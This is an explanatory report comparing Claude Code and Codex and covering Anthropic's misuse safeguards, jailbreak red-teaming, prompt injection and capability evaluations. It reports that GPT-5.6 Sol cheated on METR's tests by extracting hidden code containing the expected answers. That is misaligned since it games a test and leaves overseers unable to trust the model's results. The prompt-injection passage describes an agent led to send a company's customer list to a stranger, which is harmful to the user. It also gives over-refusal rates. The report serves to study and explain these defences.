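Codex was known for parallel work, and Claude Code caught up over the summer. Since May, one screen in Claude Code has shown every session and whether it is running, finished or waiting for the developer. Claude can also write a script that coordinates dozens or hundreds of subagents. Since June, subagents have been able to start their own subagents, in background chains up to five levels deep. Agents that edit the same files can overwrite each other's work, so Claude Code can give a session a separate working copy of the repository. Codex's cloud environments serve the same purpose.

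In August Anthropic turned on a mode in which a subagent inherits the whole conversation. The subagent knows what the developer has already ruled out, but it has to reread the conversation at every step. With a 200,000-token conversation and ten subagents taking 30 steps each, those rereads alone come to 60 million tokens. As cache reads, they cost $30 on Opus 5 and $12 on Opus 5.5. The lower cache-read price therefore matters more to someone running a team of agents than to someone running one.

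Long sessions eventually fill the context window. In Claude Code, the developer can pick a point and have everything before it replaced by a summary. OpenAI trained one of its Codex models in November 2025 to compress its own record of the session as the window filled up. Both methods lose details, and an agent that no longer has the reason for rejecting an approach may try it again.

Claude Code can also keep working until a condition is met, such as every test passing. In the desktop app, it can wait for a usage limit to reset and then retry the interrupted turn.

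### What Opus 5.5 changed in Claude Code

Claude Code has used Opus 5.5 as its default Opus model since version 2.1.280. Vonk, who runs an automated scan of AI news every morning, learned of the switch when the scan reported on Opus 5.5. The scan was already running on the new model, although Vonk had not changed any settings. The automatic switch is convenient for most people, but a company with scheduled jobs may not want the model to change overnight. Opus 5.5 also has a lower default effort level, so the same job may read fewer files before it acts.

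Anthropic sets the default model by type of account, so not everyone starts with Opus. In July it made Opus 5 the default for Max, Team Premium and pay-as-you-go Enterprise accounts and for the API, according to its notes for that week. Three weeks earlier it had made Sonnet 5 the default for Pro, Team Standard and Enterprise subscription seats. The "best" setting selects Fable if the account has access to it and Opus if not.

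Fast mode doubles the token price of Opus 5.5 to $8 for input and $40 for output, half of what fast mode costs on Fable 5.2. Subscribers have to pay for fast mode with usage credits because their plans' normal limits don't cover it. Developers can now also use it through Google Cloud, with conditions.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the same model running in a faster configuration, with no change in its abilities. It writes up to 2.5 times faster, but the tests don't run any faster:

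| A ten-minute task | Time with fast mode | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes writing, 4 minutes running tests and tools | 6.4 minutes | 36% |
| 2 minutes writing, 8 minutes running tests and tools | 8.8 minutes | 12% |

Fast mode makes the most sense for a developer who is waiting for each answer and very little sense for an overnight job with a slow test suite, because the extra cost per token is the same in both cases.

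In the second week of September, Anthropic also added a setting that caps the effort level. A company can use it to stop employees from running everything at max.

### What Astra and Sol changed in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September. It reached every paid ChatGPT plan 27 hours later, according to *GPT-6 Astra Is On Every Plan* (paddo, 2026). GPT-6 Sol followed on 22 September at half the token price of Opus 5.5, giving developers a cheaper OpenAI model for everyday work.

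Astra's clearest gain was in token efficiency. Artificial Analysis ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at max effort and found that Astra used about a third as many tokens. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much, so a task cost about the same, but the results were slightly better.

The blogger paddo had Astra review the same code at three effort levels. At low effort, it found five real bugs in 60 seconds. At max effort, it found seven in seven minutes and ranked them correctly by importance. This was a single test, so the exact numbers mean little, but they suggest using a quick review while the work is in progress and a slow one before the code goes to customers.

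Computer use lets an agent check its work in ways the project's tests don't. After fixing the delivery charge, it can open the shop, change the address and read the total on the screen. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took a little over half as long as GPT-5.6 Sol for this kind of work.

The improvement won back at least one customer. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026), who builds agents on Anthropic's models, called Astra "a generation ahead at using my computer". The gap on OSWorld was much smaller, with Astra only slightly ahead of Opus 5. But Jozefiak was comparing Astra with Fable 5.1, and speed and a well-made interface matter a lot when someone is watching the screen. Claude Code's desktop app had only just become able to use a Mac in the background while the owner kept working.

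### Tests of the model and the tool together

Artificial Analysis has a separate Coding Agent Index, which scores a model in a particular tool. In early September, before Opus 5.5 came out, the results were:

| Model and tool | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 67 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | About 67 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | About 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 65 |

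The index then had just over 300 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of two to three points, so Fable 5.1's lead over Astra could easily be luck. Specific Labs ranked the two in the same order, but that doesn't rule out luck, because all 640 of its runs, across eight combinations of model and harness, used the same ten tasks.

The difference in cost was far larger. Astra matched Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task, and since both had the same token prices, the whole saving came from using fewer tokens. Astra used a fifth as many tokens as Opus 5 at xhigh, at twice the price per token, so it probably cost around 40% as much. Where cache reads are a large part of the bill, Opus 5.5's lower prices alone would close most of that gap.

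Nobody should use the September scores to choose a tool in December. Artificial Analysis has revised the index three times since version 1.4, which it introduced in August, and has replaced or upgraded most of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1, which dates from November. It has 322 tasks, with three attempts at each, and gives equal weight to three benchmarks:

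- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 changes to real open-source projects. A change that a maintainer would have to reject scores zero, and an acceptable one scores between 70% and 100%.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 jobs on a command line, which the agent passes or fails.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how existing code works. It tests the first step of the loop, and an answer has to meet every criterion.

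An attempt that crashes, runs out of time or ends in a refusal scores zero, so the index also measures reliability. The agents have internet access on FrontierCode, and an agent that cheats by looking up the project's real solution also scores zero on that task. GPT-6 Luna grades the code changes and Opus 5.5 reviews suspicious attempts, so each company has a model among the judges.

It is still unclear how much a model's score depends on the harness, the tool it runs in. In SciWorkBench, the same model's scores in Claude Code and Codex differed by 6 to 15 points. imec, a Belgian research center, tested two models in three harnesses and found that the harness barely mattered. All the combinations solved between 44% and 53% of the coding tasks, and switching harness changed the result by only two or three tasks. Different harnesses and different kinds of work could explain the disagreement.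 Artificial Analysis now also runs GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash in a range of harnesses, which is the right way to measure the harness's effect because the model stays the same.

### How much people use each tool

Amplifying's *Compare Coding Agents* estimates each tool's output from public activity on GitHub, the main site where developers share code. A *commit* is a saved change, and a *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes into a project.

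| Public GitHub activity, estimated | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Commits attributed to Claude | 12.5 million | |
| Pull requests opened by the agent | 4.2 million | 5.1 million |

Only the second row compares the two tools in the same unit, and there Codex is about a fifth ahead. The largest number doesn't show that Claude Code is more than twice as popular, because one pull request often contains many commits. Even the second row favors Codex, whose figure comes from cloud tasks that naturally end in a pull request, while someone using Claude Code in a terminal may well open the pull request by hand. Amplifying relies on traces that the tools leave and is still refining its method. Its data excludes private company code, where much of the paid use presumably happens.

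### Why teams switch tools or pay for both

Benchmarks calculate the cost of each task from the tokens it uses, but many developers pay a monthly subscription. An extra task costs them nothing until they reach a usage limit, when they may be locked out for the afternoon. Higher effort and subagents both use up the limits faster. Jozefiak complained that Fable 5.1 had become "better and hungrier".

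Limits also change at short notice. On 14 September, Anthropic permanently raised its weekly limits by 25%, but this replaced a temporary 50% increase, so anyone who had been using the full allowance lost about 17% of it (125 ÷ 150 = 0.83). According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI development software, Anthropic first presented the change as a plain increase and only later acknowledged the reduction. Eight days after the change, it raised the limits on most plans again to launch Opus 5.5. A second subscription is a fairly cheap way to keep working despite these changes, at least for a professional whose time is worth more than the plan costs.

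Safeguards interrupt work differently in the two tools. paddo noted that Astra refuses by default to write exploits (code that attacks a security flaw). In Claude Code, a fallback model can finish the job, perhaps less well, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* tracks how often the fallback is used. This hardly matters to most programmers, but security teams could find that either tool fails at the work they bought it for.

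*GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) recommended splitting the work by difficulty, with Sol for routine changes, repetitive edits and writing tests, and Opus 5.5 for unclear bugs, changes across a whole repository and long runs without supervision. At September prices, the 100-step run cost $3.98 with Opus 5.5 and $2.88 with Sol, so if Sol succeeds half the time, Opus 5.5 has to succeed 69% of the time to cost the same per finished task. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time checking each attempt, Opus 5.5 only has to succeed 57% of the time.

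By December both tools had stronger models: Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Codex. Anyone who chose a tool based on the September models has reason to try the other one again. Trying both is easy because they work on ordinary files in a repository. A team can give each tool the same twenty old bugs and count how many fixes its engineers would accept, or have one tool write the code and the other review it.

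## How misuse safeguards work and what they block

Anthropic runs automated checks called *classifiers* alongside Opus 5.5. When they flag a request in a risky field, a less capable *fallback model* takes over, so a security team using Opus 5.5 may get back work by an older model. In the benchmark runs, the fallback was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology and the development of language models.

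### The path of a flagged request

Anthropic described the design in July, in the system card for Opus 5. Suppose someone asks the model to write a working attack on a flaw in a web server:

1. As the model processes the request, a small program called a *probe* reads the model's internal activity and looks for signs of a cyberattack. The probe screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags the exchange, a second language model judges it. Anthropic trained this model for the job, and its verdict and the probe's together decide whether to block the exchange.
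3. If they block it, the fallback model answers instead. For a developer who has no fallback model switched on, the request simply fails.

The probe takes little extra computation because the model produces the internal activity anyway. If the probe flags 2 exchanges in every 100, Anthropic runs the second model on only those 2. But the second model is not run on exchanges the probe misses, so it makes sense for the probe to flag too much and for the second model to clear the harmless cases.

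Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks that its automated attackers had generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they can enable large-scale abuse.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A harmless request can therefore trigger a fallback because of something in a file. This is more likely in an agent's run than in a single question. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 100-step run would have a 9.5% chance of at least one.

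Anthropic has published less about how Opus 5.5's classifiers work. Anthropic writes in the system card that the cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5, and the benchmark runs show that the handovers are still in place. The two-stage design has very probably carried over too, with stricter settings.

### What the cyber rules allow

The policy that Opus 5.5 shares with Opus 5 depends on whether a skill helps attackers or defenders more.

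| Request | Treatment for ordinary users |
|---|---|
| Writing secure code, fixing a known flaw, responding to a break-in | Allowed |
| Looking for flaws in source code | Allowed |
| Looking for flaws in a compiled program | Blocked |
| Writing an exploit or attacking a network to test it | Blocked |

Source code is the text programmers write, and a compiled program is the version a computer runs, which people can't easily read. A program's developers have the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version. Anthropic acknowledges that the rule is crude, since some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons.

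Professional defenders can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some of the blocks. On Opus 5, members could do bug bounty work and vulnerability research, and companies could also apply to do network penetration testing. 三村 (2026) reported in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* that Anthropic planned to extend the programme to Opus 5.5. Enterprise customers also have Claude Security, which Anthropic runs on Mythos 5.1.

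### What is new for an Opus model

The safeguards that Anthropic developed for its most capable models change little in cybersecurity, because Opus 5 already had Fable 5's cyber safeguards, except that it was allowed to look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 later got the same exception, and by September all of these models had much the same rules.

The biology safeguards changed more. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more biological risk than Mythos 5 and gave Opus 5 only the protections of Opus 4.8, so biology questions did not trigger a fallback. Opus 5.5 performed much like Mythos 5.1 in the biological and chemical tests, and it has the expanded safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

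Another safeguard sends requests for work on advanced language models to Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5. Darth Sahara (2026) overstated this in the headline *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* ("Anthropic has forbidden Opus 5.5 to help develop LLMs"). Anthropic had previously adopted a similar handover to an Opus model for Fable 5. It replaced a different kind of safeguard that Fable 5 had at launch, according to the list of changes in *claude fable 5*, a copy of the model's system card.

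These differences explain the choice of fallback model. Opus 5 also has biology classifiers but lacks the expanded safeguards, so it can answer some biology questions that Opus 5.5 passes to it. Sending it a blocked cyber request would be pointless because its own classifiers would pass the request on to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's top-tier safeguards also protect against *distillation*, in which a developer trains a rival model on Claude's outputs. Distillation mainly threatens Anthropic's business, though the rival model would also lack Claude's classifiers. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Fable 5. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

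A model's reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it records how the model reached its answer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits* that in August researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from 6,708 public records of agent runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The blocks contained 62 access keys for online services and 33 passwords, so leaked reasoning can harm customers as well as the developer.

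Six days after releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic added classifiers to Sonnet 5.5 that block attempts to extract its reasoning. It also tied each piece of stored reasoning to the account that produced it. These measures can't stop a rival from training on the finished answers, which every paying customer receives.

Sonnet 5.5 was also the first Sonnet to get cyber safeguards of this kind, with Sonnet 5 as its fallback. Anthropic said it added them because Sonnet 5.5's cyber abilities are comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic therefore applies these safeguards based on a model's abilities, even on a cheaper tier.

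### How well Opus 5.5 can attack computers

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 matches or beats both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card. The July results for Opus 5, from tests Anthropic ran with the safeguards off, give a sense of how capable Opus 5.5 is at cyber tasks.

| Anthropic's tests, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
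| Complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. Mythos 5.1 does at least as well as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cyber tests, so Opus 5.5, which matches Mythos 5.1, can probably exploit flaws about as well as Mythos 5. Falling back to Opus 4.8 removes most of this ability, since that model produced a working Firefox exploit in only 9% of its attempts.

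CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The model works in a simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees, some more careful about security than others. 三村 gives September scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5, again without safeguards.

In July Anthropic had reported 33.7% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark. The model had not changed, so Anthropic must have changed the challenges or how it ran them, and the July and September scores aren't comparable. The July version had only nine challenges. If the September version was similarly small, Opus 5.5's lead of 5.9 points over Mythos 5.1 is about half a challenge and could easily be chance.

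The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. Opus 5 took over a corporate network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with basic defenses, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. It failed to complete an attack on an industrial control system. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly protected company networks once it had a way in, and was about as capable of this as Mythos 5.

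That seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5. The likely explanation is that the institute's networks contain weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, that an attacker can use without writing difficult new exploits. Many real networks have the same weaknesses, but they may also have defenders, and nobody responded to the attacks in the simulations.

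Anthropic found no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop "novel offensive capabilities". It is therefore mostly guarding against the risk that the model could make known kinds of attack faster and cheaper, and let less skilled people carry them out.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic rates a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A critical jailbreak would be severe by all four measures. Anthropic has found no evidence of one for Opus 5.5, and it considers the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1.

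The strength of that evidence depends on how hard testers tried to get past the safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an AI attacker that called the protected model up to 400 times per task. The attacker had goals such as deploying ransomware, and it very rarely succeeded. Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan failed with 150 attempts per task.

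These results show that the safeguards hold up against a few skilled people over a few weeks. Once a model is on sale, far more people can attack it, for as long as they like. Anthropic does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

### The cost of a wider safety margin

Because Opus 5.5 is so capable, Anthropic has temporarily set its cyber classifiers to intervene at weaker signs of danger. Anthropic accepts that this causes more false alarms while it works on reducing them. The policy on what to block is the same as for Opus 5, so the extra interventions affect requests that only look as if they might violate it.

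Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests on security topics are real attacks:

| Invented example | Normal margin | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks caught | 95% | 98% |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 1% | 2% |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 19,980 |

In this example, the wider margin stops 30 more attacks but interrupts almost 10,000 more harmless requests, and about 95% of all interventions are mistakes. The wider margin can still be reasonable if one successful attack could cost millions and a false alarm means a developer gets a weaker answer. It also slows an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 35 attempts for an even chance of success under the wider margin, compared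 with 14 under the normal one.

Anthropic's statements suggest that the classifiers on Fable 5 raised the most false alarms at launch, those on Fable 5.1 raised fewer, and those on Opus 5 were less likely to intervene than either. In a sample of purely defensive coding sessions, Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's. Opus 5.5 has the wider margin that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, so developers who move to it from Opus 5 should expect more interruptions.

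AutomationBench gives some idea of how the classifiers affect office work, because every intervention counted as a failure. Opus 5.5 scored 40.0%, just behind Astra's 41.4%. False alarms alone would explain its second place if the classifiers stopped more than about 3.4% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 would have passed those at the same rate as the others.

Scientists complained most about Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions among the problems that Opus 5 solved. Opus 5.5 brings back the biology safeguards and probably some of the false alarms. These are less of a problem this time because biology questions fall back to Opus 5, whereas with Fable 5 they fell back to Opus 4.8. Security questions still fall back to Opus 4.8.

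### What the model refuses by itself

Classifiers are the second line of defense. Anthropic also trains the model to turn down harmful requests, and it tests this training without the classifiers. For Opus 5, it used prompts in seven languages covering 16 areas of its usage policy, with these results:

| Opus 5, July 2026 | Through the API, without a system prompt | In the Claude app |
|---|---|---|
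| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Appropriate behavior throughout child-safety conversations | 86% | 99% |

A *system prompt* is standing instructions given to the model before the user's message. The one in the Claude app cut harmful answers by 60% but made refusals of harmless requests five times as common, though both rates are still low. Developers who build on the API don't get these instructions automatically, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards if their users may include children or people with bad intentions.

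Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones. In longer conversations, where a simulated user tried to steer the model towards something harmful, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. The two models did about the same on child safety and mental health.

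Anthropic probably depends more on the model's judgment in the two areas that regressed, because the handovers to weaker models are for cybersecurity, biology, model development and distillation. It also monitors use in other ways, including reviews after the fact.

Influence operations are the greater concern, because the model has also become better at them. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated campaign. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic had judged that the equivalent variant of Opus 5 was still well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself.

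The results for agents are more mixed. Anthropic compared several models in Claude Code and in computer use, again without the production safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with the largest share of legitimate and dual-use security tasks (dual-use tasks could serve either attack or defense), but it also refused the smallest share of malicious requests.

Opus 5.5 seems more willing to help with security work in general. If it had become better at telling attackers from defenders, it would have helped defenders more while refusing attackers at least as often. Defenders benefit from a more willing model, but the classifiers then have to stop requests that an earlier model would have refused. If an attacker gets past the classifiers, Opus 5.5 is also less likely to refuse than the other models in the comparison, and it is more skilled than Opus 5. The wider safety margin therefore makes sense given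 the model's behavior as well as its abilities.

### Prompt injection

In the cases so far, the user is the possible attacker, but in a *prompt injection* the user is the victim of someone who hides hostile instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, an agent comparing suppliers for a company might open a web page containing a hidden instruction to send the company's customer list to a stranger.

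Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test that Anthropic reports. Opus 5 was already a strong baseline, with large gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and web browsing. 三村 also reports a Gray Swan test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent handles. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 were in the group with the lowest rate of successful attacks among the models that Anthropic compared.

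A low attack success rate can still be too high for an agent that reads thousands of pages. If one hostile page in 1,000 succeeded, an agent that read 500 such pages would have a 39% chance of obeying at least one. A company can limit the damage by giving the agent access only to what the job needs, so that an agent comparing suppliers can't open the customer list.

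## Tests for weapons knowledge and for speeding up AI research

Anthropic chose the safeguards for Opus 5.5 after testing what the model could do without them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) covers abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, including helping with chemical or biological weapons and automating AI research. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 could help people make known weapons but not develop new ones, and that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's own development. It has since reached the same conclusion about weapons for a stronger model. Seven weeks after the launch, it announced that it had met the threshold for AI research.

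### From test results to a release decision

Each threshold in the RSP describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself and brings in outside evaluators for some, according to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, picks safeguards to match and publishes its findings.

The scores inform that judgment but don't settle it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on a later system card, describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". When a new model scores somewhat higher than the last one, Anthropic decides whether the difference is large enough to matter. Mowshowitz has reviewed many of these cards and thinks most decisions turn out well.

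Anthropic makes its wider argument about risk in a periodic Risk Report, so the system card for a new model mainly has to explain what that model changes. When Opus 5.5 came out, the latest edition was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. Its analysis of misalignment centers on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, so the Opus 5.5 card relied on conclusions about other models. This saves a great deal of work for a company that releases a model every few weeks, but a mistake in the Risk Report can carry over into every card that relies on it.

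The August report lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons, so verdicts on models from the spring were based on slightly different thresholds.

The report also disclosed that for 11 months Anthropic had failed to run the classifiers that should catch requests about biological weapons on its exchanges with contractors, which numbered about 400,000 a day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic can use the RSP to determine which protection a model needs, but it still has to turn that protection on everywhere people use the model.

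### Known weapons and novel weapons

The RSP has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a weapon that already exists. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An amateur trying to make a known weapon mostly lacks skill and guidance, because others have already solved the scientific problem. Developing a new weapon requires people who can tell a promising idea from a dead end, and they are scarce.

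Anthropic uses both automated tests and exercises with human participants. Two of the automated tests for CB-2 in the Mythos 5.1 card involve original biology but no weapon. In one, the model must work out how RNA sequences behave in a system whose workings it can't see, and design new sequences. In the other, it must predict which altered versions of a virus's protein shell can still package DNA. The virus is AAV, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells.

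In the exercises, people work with the model on a difficult scientific problem and submit a report, which graders score. The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Each scenario had 16 participants, who were given 16 hours. Thirteen people in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished in that time without the model.

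In the same card, graders estimated that without a model, the reports written with Opus 5.5 would take 8.4 working days to reproduce and those written with Mythos 5.2 would take 15. If 16 hours counts as two working days, Opus 5.5 made the participants about four times as fast and Mythos 5.2 more than seven times. The exact ratios mean little because they are based on graders' guesses about small groups of people, but a fourfold gain for trained scientists would be large.

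The reports were much less impressive. None from any model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2, like earlier models, cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. It was good at searching the literature and at computation, but bad at judging which technical details mattered.

This kind of weakness kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2. Anthropic reports in the system card that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the weapons tests and did not improve on several of the faults that had kept the earlier model below that threshold. Those faults limit how far it can replace scarce experts. This reasoning is sound if judgment is a team's main constraint, because a model that lacks judgment mostly helps the team produce unworkable plans faster. It is less reassuring about a team that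 already has one good expert, who could reject the bad ideas while the team still saved time by using the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that neither model has reached CB-2 but wants Anthropic to state what result would change its conclusion. This is a good objection because Anthropic compares each model with the one before, and a series of modest differences can add up to a large one. The graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the reports without the model rose by almost 80% in the seven weeks between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz also doubts that the exercises would give warning before someone finds a way around the models' faults.

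Anthropic acknowledged some uncertainty when it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The expanded biology safeguards on Opus 5.5 are therefore a useful hedge, because an attacker would still have to get past the classifiers if Anthropic has underestimated the model.

### The threshold for AI research

If a company's AI speeds up its research, the company can build the next model sooner, and that model may speed up research further. Safety work and regulation would then have less time to keep up. Anthropic's threshold therefore concerns the pace of research across the whole company, and a single benchmark score is not enough to establish that a model has crossed it.

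Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version of the RSP that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
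- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic measures the pace of progress by tracking scores on its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the best score used to rise by one point a month and now rises by two, the pace has doubled. The card for Mythos 5.1 also lists a test called CoBench, several broader internal measures of acceleration, and a review of where the model falls short of human researchers.

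The second condition is harder to check. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled, and AI accounts for 60% of the increase and extra computing power for the rest. AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of only 1.6. A strict reader of the policy would conclude that AI has not caused a doubling, but someone who follows Cotra's summary could still decide that the doubling is "plausibly" due to AI, since AI is the largest cause.

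Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 to be as good as Mythos 5.1 or slightly better at AI research, and far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". That wording excludes short bursts of progress and gains from computing power. The finding also covers only the acceleration Anthropic had measured, while the threshold includes acceleration it expects. The finding is compatible with a considerable speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same card as putting the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

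### METR's ten days with the model

METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

METR had 10 business days and five tasks to answer these questions. One task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, was the restricted contest to train a small language model quickly. It resembles a large part of real AI research, where someone changes the method, runs it and checks whether the change helped. Another task, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a collection of rated arguments to test reasoning about questions that experiments can't settle.

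Anthropic reports that outside testing agreed with its own conclusion, which implies that METR found no dramatic acceleration on either question. METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with any RSP threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

METR's work on other Claude models fits that result. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR judged that it probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, although the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities. On 23 September, the day after Opus 5.5 came out, METR (2026) wrote that even Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.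 Opus 5.5 is weaker than Mythos 5.2, so the same should be true of it.

Tests of this kind have also become harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also found that measurement was getting harder in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

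To answer its second question, METR needs the company's own data, because API users can see how well a model does research tasks but not how fast the company behind it is working. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR's agreement is therefore better evidence about what Opus 5.5 can do than about how much AI had already sped up Anthropic.

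METR works unpaid, but AI companies give it access and free tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved it. METR's approval makes it unlikely that the summary misrepresents its views, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed. After the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, which OpenAI had the right to review and approve, METR warned readers not to treat the result as "robust formal oversight", and the same caution is sensible here.

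Anthropic names Frontier Design as the other outside tester but doesn't explain there what the tester examined or found.

### What METR found with more access

From August to October, METR investigated in much more depth. Anthropic gave it data on both stages of training and on computing use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal analyses of the speed-up, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR needed these kinds of evidence to answer its second question.

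METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Some news reports described the finding too broadly. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and AI may be improving more slowly at the parts of research that depend on taste and judgment.

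Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning or reproduce its assessment, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed where they depended on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

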